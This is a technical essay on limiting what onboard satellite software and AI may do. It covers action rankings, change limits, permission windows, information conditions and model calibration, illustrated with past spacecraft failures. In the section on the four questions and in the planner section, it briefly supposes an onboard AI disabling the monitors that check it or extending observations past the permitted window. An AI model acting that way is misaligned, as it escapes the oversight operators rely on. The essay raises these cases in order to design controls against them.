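Many actions that are not mission-critical still differ greatly in their consequences. One precedent for grading them is the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E. According to LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, the standard combines four severity categories with five categories of software control over the hardware. This combination determines the minimum safety work the software needs. For a satellite, four questions can help operators judge severity.

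Whoever decides which actions to delegate should first ask whether an action's result can be undone, and then what the action uses up. Reversibility is the basis of the ECSS distinction between temporary and permanent degradation. ECSS also requires that missions can determine how much remains of any resource that limits their lifetime, including propellant, battery capacity and instrument coolant.

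Whether an action can be delegated also depends on who else it can affect. The design principles of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, JPL (2025), treat harm to other current or future missions, including from orbital debris, separately from failure of the mission itself. This separation is useful because a satellite's owner can accept risks to the satellite but cannot accept risks on behalf of everyone else in orbit.

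Finally, operators should ask whether harm can occur before the next contact. A heater left on by mistake may take a day to cause damage, so people can switch it off at the next pass, but they cannot undo a collision.

The answers below are illustrative and would vary between missions.

| Action | Can it be undone? | What does it use up? | Whom else can it affect? | Can harm occur before contact? |
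|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an image | Yes, if the image remains | Computing time | People who rely on the label | Rarely, unless software acts on it |
| Delete an image | No | Nothing | People who needed the image | Yes, the loss is immediate |
| Repoint the camera | Yes, except for missed images | Some battery charge | Customers who lose an image | Rarely |
| Change attitude or power mode | Usually | Battery charge, perhaps propellant | Users who lose service | Yes, through lost power or contact |
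| Change orbit | Only with another burn | Propellant | Operators of nearby satellites | Yes |
| Approach another object | Until a collision | Propellant | The object's owner and, through debris, others | Yes, perhaps within minutes |
| Touch the object | Often not | Propellant, perhaps a single-use mechanism | The object's owner and, through debris, others | Yes, at once |

Repointing here means a brief turn towards a target and back. A change of attitude or power mode lasts longer and affects the whole satellite, for instance by turning its solar panels away from the Sun or shutting down equipment to save power.

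Changing orbit ranks higher because even a small burn has effects that grow with time. If a burn changes a satellite's speed along a low orbit by 10 centimetres per second, then after a three-hour gap between passes the satellite will be about 3 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been. That could create a close approach that no one had predicted. A reverse burn can restore the speed, but it uses more propellant and does not put the satellite back where it would have been.

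The ranking also shows how precisely people should specify the target. A description is enough for labelling an image, since the label can be corrected later. Before the satellite approaches or touches an object, people should have named that particular object as the target, and the satellite should have identified it by more than its appearance.

### Where the order is disputable

Deletion comes second in the table because it leaves the satellite as healthy as before. The ECSS definition of permanent mission degradation supports this placement because it covers functions that the satellite can no longer perform. After erasing an image, a satellite can still take new ones, but it cannot photograph a past event such as an eruption. Deletion moves up beside changing orbit if operators rank each action by its worst answer, but stays near the bottom if they give more weight to the satellite's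 survival.

How much authority the AI should have over a file depends on what the file contains. A cloudy picture of farmland may be worthless if the satellite will pass over again in a few days. The record of a fault could be worth more than any image. JPL wants missions to preserve the data that investigators need, even if the spacecraft is lost, and considers this a way to protect other missions that might otherwise suffer the same fault.

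"Delete a file" is too broad for one action class. Operators might let software erase cloudy images immediately but forbid it to erase fault records. For other files, they could require two steps, as with arming and firing. The software would mark a file for deletion, and the satellite would erase it only after a pass in which people had a chance to object.

Repointing can also be much riskier. If a turn sweeps a sensitive telescope across the Sun, the light may permanently ruin the detector. Operators could delegate turns that stay well away from the Sun and require approval for the rest.

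The four questions work least well for commands that change the satellite's own protections. Disabling a fault monitor is easy to reverse, uses nothing up and harms nobody at the time, so it would rank about as low as labelling an image. The damage comes later, when a fault occurs and the satellite does not respond. ECSS requires that a function disabled by the ground in normal operation stay off until the ground enables it again. Operators also need to stop the onboard AI from disabling the monitors that check it. They should exclude those commands by name, because the ranking alone would allow the AI to use them.

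## How much the satellite may change

A permitted action on a permitted target can still do damage if it is too large or if the satellite repeats it too often. Operators therefore need to limit how much the satellite may change each part of the mission state. One kind of limit is rarely enough, because a limit on the size of each change may not prevent damage from many small changes.

### Four kinds of limit

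A *per-action limit* caps one burn, one turn or one recording. A *cumulative limit* caps the total over a period, such as all the burns in three months. A *rate limit* caps how quickly changes may happen, which gives people or other software time to notice a problem. A *reserve* is an amount the onboard software may never use, even if every other limit allows it.

The table shows what these limits might be for a satellite like the one that photographs wildfires, if it also had small thrusters. The numbers are invented.

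| Part of mission state | One action | Running total | Rate | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-v | 1 cm/s | 30 cm/s in any 90 days | One burn per orbit | 10 m/s |
| Displacement from planned orbit | 400 m by next contact | 1 km by next contact | 400 m per orbit | Last 500 m of its assigned slot |
| Pointing | 25 degrees from straight down | 20 minutes per orbit with panels off the Sun | 2 degrees per second | Camera at least 30 degrees from the Sun |
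| Battery charge | 1% | 10% per orbit | 5% in ten minutes | 30% |
| Temperature of a unit | 5°C | 10°C above its usual level | 1°C per minute | 5°C inside its tested range |
| Equipment settings | One unit switched | Three switches a day | One switch per orbit | One working receiver always on |
| Stored data | 400 MB | 4 GB a day | 800 MB per orbit | 1 GB for fault records |

Operators can work out each limit from the harm they want to avoid. A solar panel that faces the Sun loses 9% of its power if the satellite turns it 25 degrees away, half at 60 degrees and all at 90. A brief turn loses little energy, so the time spent off the Sun matters as much as the angle. NASA lost contact with its Lunar Trailblazer probe the day after its launch in February 2025. NASA's *LTB Anomaly Review Board DPMC Briefing* (2025) reports that the probe's solar arrays pointed away from the Sun and that it entered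 a cold state with low power and no attitude control. It could not make its planned manoeuvres and never reached its intended orbit around the Moon. A limit on pointing therefore also protects power, temperature and the orbit.

The battery reserve has to power the satellite through Earth's shadow and leave enough charge for safe mode. Each unit's temperature limits come from the range over which engineers tested it, narrowed by a margin because part of the unit may be hotter than the spot where the sensor sits.

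Operators cannot cap changes to equipment settings with a running total, as they can propellant use, so they limit which combinations the software may choose and how often it may switch. If the software changes one unit at a time, it can return to a recent arrangement that worked. These limits depend on accurate readings, however. According to the Aerospace Corporation, radiation tripped a circuit breaker on the IMAGE satellite and turned off its only transponder, the radio unit that receives commands. The breaker's status still read as on, so the fault software did not reset it, and the ground could no longer reach the satellite. A rule that one receiver must stay on would not have caught the failure, because the software would have relied on the same false reading. Software could also check how long it has been since a command last arrived.

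Stored data needs a limit on the number of deletions as well as on the space in use. Otherwise, the software could stay within the space limit by erasing an old image for every new one it saves.

### Why a burn of one centimetre per second matters

A satellite a little over 500 km up travels at about 7.6 km/s and completes an orbit in 95 minutes. Even a burn that changes its speed by 1 cm/s causes a growing drift, because it changes how long each orbit takes.

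Suppose the burn pushes the satellite forward. The energy of an orbit, per kilogram of satellite, is

$$\frac{v^2}{2} - \frac{\mu}{r} = -\frac{\mu}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed, *r* is the distance from Earth's centre, *a* is half the length of the orbit's longest axis and μ is a constant for the strength of Earth's gravity. A short burn changes *v* before *r* has time to change. It therefore raises the energy by *v*Δ*v*, and *a* has to grow to match. In a circular orbit, where *v*² = μ/*a*, this works out as

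$$\Delta a = \frac{2a\,\Delta v}{v}$$

Kepler's third law makes the time for one orbit, *T*, proportional to *a* to the power 3/2. For small changes, the percentage increase in *T* is therefore one and a half times the percentage increase in *a*:

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T} = \frac{3}{2}\,\frac{\Delta a}{a} = \frac{3\,\Delta v}{v}$$

The satellite returns to the point of the burn late by Δ*T*. Without the burn, it would have travelled a further *v*Δ*T* by then, which equals 3Δ*vT*. Every later orbit adds the same delay, so after a time *t* the satellite is behind its original position by about

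$$d \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$$

A forward burn of 1 cm/s makes each orbit about 22.5 milliseconds longer. After one orbit, the satellite is about 170 metres behind where it would have been, and after a day it is 2.6 km behind. It falls behind because speeding up puts it in a larger orbit, which takes longer. A backward burn of the same size would move it ahead by the same distance. The formula works best over whole orbits. For the first 19 minutes after the forward burn, the satellite is up to 4 metres ahead. The formula also leaves out drag from the thin upper atmosphere, which shifts the satellite even without a burn.

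The height changes much less. It rises by about 18 metres on average, from zero at the point of the burn to about 36 metres on the opposite side of the orbit. A limit of 100 metres on height alone would therefore allow a burn that moves the satellite kilometres along its path.

A limit on delta-v does not by itself limit displacement, because displacement also depends on the direction of the burn and on how accurately the satellite points. If the satellite makes the same 1 cm/s burn straight up, it swings up to 36 metres behind its original position and comes back once per orbit, with almost no lasting drift. If it burns sideways, it moves about 9 metres to either side. But if it points one degree off while burning straight up, a small part of the thrust acts along its path and can produce a drift of about 45 metres a day.

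Operators can also use the formula to find the largest burn that a displacement limit allows. If the satellite must stay within 1 km of its planned position until the next contact, three hours away, a burn may change its speed along its path by at most 3.1 cm/s. If the next contact is a day away, the maximum is 0.4 cm/s. Since a pass can fail, it would be prudent to use the time to the pass after next in this calculation. Because drift grows with time, an early burn to avoid a collision can be smaller than a late one.

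### Fifty small burns

If the envelope has only a per-action limit of 1 cm/s, the software can make fifty burns and use 50 cm/s in total without exceeding the limit. A per-action limit bounds the total only if something also limits the number of actions.

Fifty forward burns raise the average height of the orbit by about 900 metres. At one burn per orbit, they take a little over three days, and by the end the satellite is about 218 km behind where it would have been without them. The distance is so large because the effect of each burn accumulates with every orbit, over fifty orbits for the first burn, forty-nine for the second, and so on.

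If the satellite alternates forward and backward burns, each backward burn stops the drift that the previous burn started. The satellite ends up only about 4 km out of place, but it has still used 50 cm/s. Operators therefore need to add up the size of every burn, regardless of direction, to track propellant, but account for each burn's direction and timing to track displacement.

A cumulative limit that resets on fixed dates can also allow too much change in a short time. If the software receives a new 30 cm/s each quarter, it could use one allowance on 31 March and the next on 1 April. The table avoids this by limiting the total in *any* 90 days, and its limit of one burn per orbit further slows how quickly the software can use that total.

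### One tank, two functions

Operators base the propellant budget on how much is left in the tank. Suppose the satellite has enough propellant to change its velocity by 12 m/s. Operators reserve 10 m/s for lowering the orbit at the end of the mission and for emergency burns that they order themselves. Of the remaining 2 m/s, they release 30 cm/s to the onboard software for 90 days. The software can make thirty burns of 1 cm/s before it must request more.

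Estimates of remaining propellant are uncertain, so operators should compare the reserve with the low end of the estimate. If the reserve is 10 m/s and the satellite could have anywhere from 11 to 13 m/s left, they can count on only 1 m/s above the reserve.

Two onboard functions, such as one that maintains altitude against drag and one that avoids debris, may draw on the same budget. Suppose 1.5 cm/s is left and both request 1 cm/s at once. If each request is checked against the budget before the other is deducted, both pass, and together they exceed the budget by 0.5 cm/s. To prevent this, the satellite should keep a single account of the budget, handle one request at a time, and deduct the full amount before the thrusters fire. It can return any unused part after measuring the burn.

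The account should also predict the combined effect of both burns on the orbit. Two burns that are each small enough may together move the satellite too far, or one function may keep reversing the other's changes. NASA's software handbook lists repeated thruster firings as an example of a critical failure and puts exhausted propellant in the next more severe class.

Sharing can also leave an urgent function with nothing because a routine one used the budget first. Operators could give each function its own allowance, but then one may run out while the other has plenty. Or they could keep a shared budget and bar the routine function from using the last 10 cm/s. This seems better if nobody can predict how often the satellite will need to avoid debris, since the routine function can still use most of the budget.

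Attitude control can use up a spacecraft's propellant with little effect on its delta-v budget, because the thrusters that turn it often fire in opposing pairs that barely change its speed along the orbit. In August 2009, NASA's LCROSS probe was towing a spent rocket stage on its way to the Moon when a fault response switched the sensors it used for attitude control. The sensor noise was within the manufacturer's specification, but the control system was sensitive enough to react to it as real motion and fired the thrusters to correct it (NASA, 2013). The probe used about 140 kg of propellant in one day, more than half of what it had left (Clark, 2009, *Managers mull options after moon mission malfunction*). Operators should therefore limit propellant in kilograms as well as delta-v, and count every attitude correction and wheel offload.

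A rate limit could have flagged the LCROSS firings early, but shutting off the thrusters would have created another danger. According to NASA's *A Test of the Flight Team* (2009), the probe needed them to keep its solar array facing the Sun, and its fault software had no option to disable them. The software detected the falling tank pressure, followed its procedure for a leaking thruster and turned on the transmitter to warn the ground, but no antenna was in view to receive the signal. A rate limit on attitude thrusters therefore needs a default action that keeps the panels in sunlight, such as accepting a larger pointing error so that the thrusters fire less often.

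### The state after the action

A check on the satellite's present state can pass an action that causes trouble an hour later. Suppose the battery is at 42%, the reserve is 30%, and a photograph would use 1%. The satellite is about to enter Earth's shadow, where it will use another 12% before its panels work again. Taking the photograph would bring the charge down to 29% instead of 30%, so the satellite should refuse. The wildfire record's 60% minimum guards against this, but it is crude because it also rules out photographs in full sunlight, when the battery would soon recharge. Temperature needs a forecast too, because heat from surrounding parts may keep warming a unit after a transmitter switches off.

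Forecasts can be wrong, so the limit should apply to the worst outcome that operators consider plausible. If thrusters may deliver 10% more than the software commands, a burn predicted to cause a drift of 2.6 km a day could cause nearly 2.9 km a day.

For an orbit change, the forecast should include the propellant needed to undo it. Suppose the satellite makes a forward burn of 1 cm/s and people decide a day later that it was a mistake. A backward burn of 1 cm/s would stop the resulting drift but leave the satellite 2.6 km behind its planned position. To get back within another day, the satellite must burn backward by 2 cm/s, which cancels the drift and starts an equal one in the other direction, and then forward by 1 cm/s to stop. Undoing the burn takes 3 cm/s in total, three times as much as making it.

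A slower return uses less propellant. A two-day return takes 1.5 cm/s to start back and 0.5 cm/s to stop, or 2 cm/s in all. If 3 cm/s is left in the budget before the original burn, the burn would leave 2 cm/s, just enough for a two-day return but not for a one-day return. If being out of place for two more days would be harmful, the software should not make the burn, even though it uses only a third of the remaining budget.

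When the software requests the burn, it is simpler to set aside the propellant needed to return, and release it once people have reviewed the new orbit. Operators could instead let the satellite use the reserve to return, but then the reserve would no longer be fully available for its intended purposes.

### How Clementine lost its propellant

Even a correct limit cannot protect a satellite if the computer that applies it stops working. Clementine, a US Department of Defense probe, mapped the Moon in early 1994 and left lunar orbit on 3 May to fly past the asteroid Geographos. NASA records that a computer problem at 14:39 Universal Time on 7 May caused a thruster to fire until it had used all its propellant, sending the spacecraft into an uncontrollable tumble. The US National Research Council says the error used up the attitude control gas and ended the plan for the flyby. *Feb. 19, 1994*,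 an article in Astronomy magazine, says the thruster fired for 11 minutes and left the probe spinning at 80 revolutions per minute. The article adds that Clementine could still have reached Geographos but could not have returned useful data.

Ganssle, an engineer writing years later, gives the most detailed description of the fault in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*. In Ganssle's account, the processor hit a floating-point exception, an error in handling decimal numbers. It had already handled about 3,000 of these, but this time its data froze. Controllers spent 20 minutes sending software resets, which had no effect, before a hardware reset brought the computer back.

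The designers had foreseen that a thruster might stay on and had written a software time limit to shut it off. The limit ran on the same processor, so it stopped when the processor froze. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, a timer that resets a computer unless working software keeps restarting the count. According to Ganssle, the project left it unused over the lead software designer's objections. Ganssle thinks the processor opened the thrusters while it was hung, whereas the Aerospace Corporation says it froze immediately after commanding a firing. Both agree that the time limit could not run.

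Ganssle notes that Clementine's software team thought a simple watchdog might not have caught this failure. A watchdog detects when a computer stops resetting its timer, but a faulty program that is still running can keep resetting it while sending harmful commands. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, reviewed 55 incidents, most of them in aerospace, and found that 85% involved wrong output from software that had not simply stopped. She puts Clementine in that group and judges that a reboot would not have cleared the problem. This fits Ganssle's account if the open thruster counts as the wrong output, since the hardware reset restarted the computer but could not restore the lost propellant.

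Haste may have contributed, as the National Research Council's *Mission Implementation* reports that the 22-month development schedule left too little time to test the flight software fully. The computer crashed many times during the mission, and the operations team was exhausted by the end of the lunar mapping. According to the Aerospace Corporation, engineers had prepared software patches for Clementine but had not uploaded them. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a very similar case, in which an upload left out the patch for a defective countdown timer, a planned independent watchdog was missing, and thrusters fired past their shutdown time. That spacecraft was probably Clementine, though the abstract does not name it.

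Engineers on NASA's NEAR asteroid probe learned from the loss and put the thruster cut-off in hardware. When NEAR's computer crashed in a similar way, its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the Aerospace Corporation says the hard-wired timer cut off each firing instantly and the probe survived. The timer enforced a per-action limit, but thousands of short firings can still use a lot of propellant. If 3,000 firings lasted a tenth of a second each, they would add up to five minutes of thrust. A cumulative limit therefore also needs a cut-off that still works if the main computer fails.

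## When permission is valid and what the satellite must know

A burn that stays within every change limit can still do harm if the satellite makes it a day late or bases it on an old estimate of its own position. Operators therefore also specify when the satellite may use a permission and what it must know first.

### Opening and closing a window

The wildfire record's window starts on 1 July and expires on 30 September. Between those dates, the permission is valid only in daylight, so it switches on and off during every orbit.

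A standard stored schedule has no such window. ECSS (2016), a European standard for commands and telemetry, defines a scheduled command by its content and release time, plus optional group labels. The satellite releases each command when it is due, even if earlier ones failed. If operators have disabled the command's group, the satellite deletes the command at its release time, and the standard does not require it to notify the ground. A draft revision was released for public review in late 2024 (ECSS, 2024).

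It is safer to store the expiry with the permission and have the satellite check it before every action than to rely on two scheduled commands, one that enables an onboard function and one that disables it. If the second command fails, the function stays enabled. The standard also doesn't specify the order of commands scheduled for the same instant, so if one window ends exactly when the next begins, the satellite might enable the function for the new window and then disable it.

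A window can also depend on the satellite's position in its orbit. *ECSS-E-ST-70-41C Status* (Valera, 2015) lists position-based scheduling among the standard onboard services. If the satellite reaches a target ten seconds later than operators predicted, a camera scheduled by clock time will start about 70 km too early, an error that scheduling by measured position avoids. But the satellite returns to the same point in its orbit every 95 minutes, so the permission still needs an end date.

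"In daylight" has to mean daylight at the target. At 550 km, a satellite can be in full sunlight while the Sun is as much as 23 degrees below the horizon on the ground directly beneath it. A light sensor on the satellite therefore cannot determine whether the target is in daylight, so the software should calculate the Sun's height above the horizon at the target.

A short window limits how long a mistaken permission can last, but it also makes permission lapse more easily. Suppose operators renew a permission at every pass, passes come every three hours, and 5% of them fail at random. With a window of just over six hours, permission lapses when two passes in a row fail, about once every seven or eight weeks, while with just over nine hours it takes three failures in a row, about once in three years. Real failures cluster, for instance when a ground station breaks down, so lapses would be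 more common than this.

Someone should look at the log before each renewal, because a permission that renews automatically never really expires. Permission for protective actions, such as switching off an overheating heater, should not expire, since a satellite may need them most when it has lost contact.

### When the clock is wrong

During an uncrewed flight in December 2019, a coding error made Boeing's Starliner capsule copy the time from its rocket before the rocket had set its own clock correctly for launch, according to NASA. The capsule's clock was off by 11 hours (Insurance Journal, 2020). After separating from the rocket, the capsule followed the timetable for a different point in the mission, failed to make the right manoeuvres and never reached the space station.

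A time window could not have helped, because the software would have checked it against the same wrong clock. Software can catch large errors by comparing the clock with an independent source, such as navigation satellite time. Operators can allow for small errors by shortening the window. If the clock may be off by two seconds, the permission should start two seconds later and end two seconds earlier.

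ECSS also requires that no telecommand cause the loss of the mission, even if the satellite executes it at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration.

### When an action outlasts its window

Suppose operators let the software move the satellite about 500 metres along its orbit between 12:00 and 18:00. The satellite burns forward by 1 cm/s, drifts for three orbits (4 hours 45 minutes), then burns backward by 1 cm/s to stop the drift. With five minutes to confirm the result, the whole move takes 4 hours 50 minutes.

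The satellite is ready at 14:00, inside the window, but the second burn would come at 18:45, after the permission has lapsed. If the software checks only the start time, it will make the first burn and then block the second. By a pass at 21:00, the satellite would be about 760 metres from where it started and still drifting.

The software therefore needs a *latest start time* as well as a *latest finish time*. If the window ends at $t_{end}$, the action takes at most $d_{max}$ and the clock may be wrong by $c$, then

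$$t_{start} \leq t_{end} - d_{max} - c$$

Here the latest finish is 18:00 and the latest start is 13:10, minus a second or two for clock error. At 14:00 the satellite should wait for a new window.

A manoeuvre that starts on time can still finish late. Suppose the first burn takes place at 13:00, but a cold thruster delays the second from 17:45 to 18:05, five minutes after the window closes. If the satellite burns then, it will drift about 36 metres more than planned. If it doesn't burn, it will drift 2.6 km every day until someone intervenes. Once the first burn ends, stopping is more dangerous than finishing, so operators should treat that burn as the *commitment point*. The satellite can cancel without harm before the first burn, but afterwards a separate permission should cover the second burn alone, for perhaps two hours beyond the normal window.

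The commitment point differs between actions. A photograph has none, because the satellite can abandon it at any moment. When a telescope turns past the Sun, the point may be about halfway through the turn, where continuing becomes quicker than going back. Operators also have to consider why the window ends. A late finish does little harm if 18:00 is only the time of their next review, but it might be worse than drifting if another spacecraft will arrive then.

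### Plans with a range of start times

In a fixed schedule, one late activity can make the next one late. *Onboard Planning and Scheduling for Autonomous Satellite Operations Towards Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Maderna and Morgese, 2026) describes a planner that keeps a range of possible times for each activity and chooses the exact time during execution. The paper calls this plan an "envelope of deterministic schedules" because each choice of times within the ranges gives one fixed schedule.

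Their planner represents the mission as timelines. Some cover things the satellite cannot change, such as eclipses and ground passes, and others cover things it can, such as its operating mode and orientation. A network links the start and end of each activity through limits of the form

$$l \leq t_j - t_i \leq u$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the times of two events, and $l$ and $u$ are the shortest and longest permitted gaps between them.

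Suppose a target is in view from 10:00 to 10:08, the turn towards it takes two to four minutes, and the image takes one. The satellite can choose when to begin the turn but not how long it takes. If it begins by 10:03, it will finish the image in time even if the turn takes four minutes, so the plan might allow any start from 09:55 to 10:03. Maderna and Morgese require every plan to be "dynamically controllable", which means the satellite can decide when to act as it goes, knowing only what has happened so far, and still meet every limit however long the uncertain activities take.

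During execution, the satellite can also change how it carries out an activity. In one example simulated by Maderna and Morgese of AIKO, a company in Turin, the satellite takes images less often over cloud and uses the battery charge it saves to observe for longer. The software makes a new plan only if resource use departs from the forecast, a fault invalidates the plan, or new information or requests arrive. Maderna and Morgese say that replanning only in these cases reduces computing and makes the satellite's behaviour more predictable, though they do not measure either effect in their paper. They have tested parts of the system in orbit and expect the first demonstration of the complete system in 2027.

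The planner draws up its own envelope of possible schedules, while a delegation envelope contains what people have permitted. The planner should therefore treat the end of each validity window as a limit in its network. Otherwise, a satellite with spare battery charge might extend an observation beyond the time its operators allowed.

### Five conditions on information

The satellite may not know enough to act even when the window is open. Operators can set conditions on the age of its data, the size of the possible error, agreement between independent sensors, the health of the equipment, and whether the situation resembles those used to test the software. The settings below are invented.

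| Condition | Wildfire image | Burn of 1 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Look-ahead picture under 60 seconds old | Position measured since the last burn |
| Error | Fire located to within 3 km | Own position known to within 100 m |
| Agreement | Star tracker and gyros within 1 degree | Star tracker and Sun sensor within 5 degrees |
| Health | Camera passed its last self-test | Thruster temperature and tank pressure normal |
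| Familiarity | Season, lighting and land cover that tests included | Propellant load that tests included |

Health checks should not depend on the unit being checked, because a unit that is off cannot report that it is too cold to start. ECSS requires that the information a satellite needs before switching a unit on or off come from a source other than that unit.

### How long a position stays useful

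The age of the satellite's estimate matters because its errors grow with time. The formula for the drift after a burn, $d \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$, also applies to an error in the satellite's estimate of its speed. If the estimate is wrong by 1 mm/s along the orbit, the predicted position is wrong by about 17 metres after one 95-minute orbit and 260 metres after a day. A thruster that delivers 10% too much on a 1 cm/s burn causes the same 1 mm/s error, which is why the table requires a new measurement after every burn.

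Operators can turn a permitted error into an expiry time. Let $E$ be the largest position error they will accept, $e_0$ the error when the satellite measured its position, and $\delta v$ the largest likely error in speed. The prediction is good enough as long as

$$e_0 + 3\,\delta v\,t \leq E$$

so it expires after

$$t = \frac{E - e_0}{3\,\delta v}$$

If operators accept a position error of up to 100 metres, and the first measurement is accurate to 10 metres in position and 1 mm/s in speed, the prediction remains usable for 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours 20 minutes. If they lower the limit to 50 metres, it remains usable for about 3 hours 40 minutes. With the 100-metre limit but a speed error of up to 5 mm/s, it remains usable for only 100 minutes.

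Errors in the drag estimate shorten these times. An error $a$ in the estimated deceleration adds about $\frac{3}{2}at^2$ to the position error after time $t$. An error of $10^{-8}\ \mathrm{m/s^2}$ adds only about half a metre in the first orbit, but 112 metres in a day. In the first example, it would make the permission expire about an hour earlier. The drag error can change when the Sun heats the upper atmosphere, so operators should use a pessimistic value for $a$.

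The age of information has to be counted from the moment of measurement. If the ground tracks a satellite at 09:00 and sends up the result at 12:00, the position is three hours old when it arrives. Combining readings of different ages can also give a false picture. ECSS requires a satellite to send a reading in the same packet as any other readings from that equipment needed to interpret it, partly to avoid inconsistencies between readings taken at different times.

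### How Hitomi rejected the right answer

Recent data can still be wrong, so ECSS requires at least two independently obtained measurements of the state of every mission-critical function. Two measurements can reveal an error, but software still needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. A poor rule contributed to the loss of Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, on 26 March 2016. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by JAXA, Japan's space agency, reconstructs the loss from telemetry and simulations. JAXA had no telemetry from the minutes in which the fault began, so that part of its account is an inference.

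Hitomi used gyros to measure how fast it was rotating. Gyro readings have a small offset, which the software estimated by comparing them with readings from a star tracker. That morning the satellite finished turning to a new target shortly after a ground pass ended. When the star tracker came back into use at about 04:10 Japanese time, the software restarted its estimate with a setting that gave the first readings heavy weight, so that observations could begin sooner. The estimated offset jumped, as it had after earlier turns. Further star readings had always brought it down, but this time the tracker stopped tracking stars almost at once, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.

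The software wrongly calculated that Hitomi was rotating and used the reaction wheels to stop it, which set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees per hour. By 04:14 the star tracker was producing readings again, but designers had told the software to ignore them whenever they differed from the calculated attitude by more than one degree. An error of 21.7 degrees per hour exceeds that limit in less than three minutes, so from then on the software rejected the star tracker's correct readings and kept using its own calculation.

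The one-degree rule was itself an information condition. Its designers reasonably wanted to filter out brief noise from the star tracker, but they set no limit on how long the software could keep rejecting readings.

A Sun sensor could have exposed the error. The project did not use it for this check because it was accurate over only 20 degrees and normal observations could tilt the satellite by 30, which could have triggered safe mode needlessly. The fault software instead used the Sun direction that it calculated from the wrong attitude, so the check could not detect the error. Stations in Spain and Australia received telemetry that showed the wrong attitude and falling power, but JAXA was using overseas passes to measure the satellite's distance and was not monitoring the telemetry.

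Because the satellite's attitude was wrong, its magnetic coils could not properly remove momentum from the wheels. At the last contact, the wheels' stored momentum had reached 112 newton-metre-seconds, against a limit of 120. It passed the limit soon afterward, and Hitomi entered a safe mode that uses thrusters to find the Sun.

Hitomi's thruster settings were wrong. Operators had sent new settings on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom that changed its balance. Someone at a support company had left minus signs on numbers that should have been positive. Nobody tested the new settings on the simulator, and JAXA did not check whether anyone had. The thrusters therefore spun the satellite faster, until its solar panels and the boom broke off.

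JAXA concluded that software should not reject a star tracker's data for long periods. When star data are unavailable, it concluded, the software should check the attitude against the measured Sun direction or the power from the solar panels. Its analysis indicates that with a wider-view Sun sensor, Hitomi would have entered a safe mode that uses only the reaction wheels and reset the false estimate without firing a thruster.

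A health condition might have prevented the situation. The star tracker had misbehaved 19 times since launch, and JAXA had not finished checking it. Operators could have allowed turns only during ground passes until the tracker passed its tests, though this would have reduced observing time. However, an onboard information condition would not have helped detect the minus signs, because the satellite had nothing to compare the settings with. People on the ground had to check the settings before sending them.

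### The conditions in which people tested the AI

Learned software needs a further condition, because even when the sensors work properly, it can encounter a scene unlike any in its training or tests. For a satellite that detects wildfires, the University of York's *1.1.3 Defining the operating environment* advises developers to specify the time of day, time of year, region and who will use the results, because each affects what the camera records or what the system has to achieve. They should also consider degraded sensors, computer errors caused by radiation, and inputs that were rare in the training data.

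The York project's requirements covered Oregon in the daytime but did not specify the time of year. Its simulation covered one strip of Oregon on one day in September. A successful run would therefore only weakly support using the same detector in Oregon in January, and would support using it in Portugal even less. Operators could limit the permission to late summer in Oregon or run more tests.

The guidance identifies two hazards for emergency services: a fire that nobody responds to in time, and a crew sent to a place with no fire. An information condition trades one hazard against the other. If the satellite stays silent whenever a scene looks unfamiliar, fewer crews go to the wrong place, but more fires are missed. Operators might therefore let the satellite report an unfamiliar hot spot, clearly marked as doubtful, but forbid it to drop other work to photograph the spot.

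### Why a confident model may be wrong

The model's own score does not reliably show when a scene is unfamiliar. A score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of fire only if the detector is *calibrated*. Developers test this by scoring many known examples and counting how many at each score are fires. If only 500 of 1,000 examples scored at 0.80 are fires, the wildfire record's threshold lets through far more false alarms than intended.

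Calibration also holds only for inputs like those the developers used to calibrate. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured what happens when the inputs differ. Their network finds 11 known points on a spacecraft in a camera image, and software can use those points to calculate the craft's pose (its position and orientation). They trained the network on computer-generated images because images from orbit with known poses are hard to get.

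They then used a method that replaces a single answer with a set of possible poses and promises that the set will contain the true one 90% of the time. For each labelled test image, it computes

$$s = \max_k \; p_k \,\lVert y_k - q_k \rVert$$

where $q_k$ is the predicted place of point $k$, $y_k$ is its true place and $p_k$ is the network's confidence. The score is therefore highest when the network is both confident and badly wrong. With 999 test images, the method takes the 900th smallest score as its threshold, τ. On a new image, it draws a circle of radius $\tau/p_k$ around each predicted point and keeps every pose that puts all 11 points inside their circles. If no pose fits, the set is empty, which warns that the estimate is unreliable.

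The promise holds if the new images come from the same source as the test images. Chenni and colleagues deliberately broke that assumption by setting the threshold with computer-generated images and applying it to laboratory photographs of a model spacecraft, some taken in soft light and some under a harsh lamp. They then tried to correct the mismatch by using a second network to make the computer-generated images look like the photographs before setting the threshold.

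| Images used to set the threshold | Photographs | True pose in the set | Empty set | Wrong without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | Soft light | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Computer-generated | Harsh lamp | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Altered to look real | Soft light | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Altered to look real | Harsh lamp | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

Under the harsh lamp, nearly one in five sets looked valid but did not contain the true pose. For a satellite approaching another spacecraft, this is worse than an empty set, which would at least signal that it should stop. The remedy reduced these failures to about 3% but required larger circles. In two example images, their median radius rose from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

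The remedy's second network was trained on the same photographs used in the test, an advantage that a real mission may lack. Chenni and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that the remedy will work with other spacecraft or lighting. Also, none of the photographs were taken in orbit.

Few teams that put AI on Earth-observation satellites appear to measure uncertainty. *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (2025), a review of models that run on reprogrammable chips, found only one study that did. That study's software ran each image through the network several times with random parts switched off, and treated disagreement between runs as a sign of uncertainty. This takes extra computing, and Chenni and colleagues caution that such estimates carry no guarantee and become less reliable on unfamiliar data.

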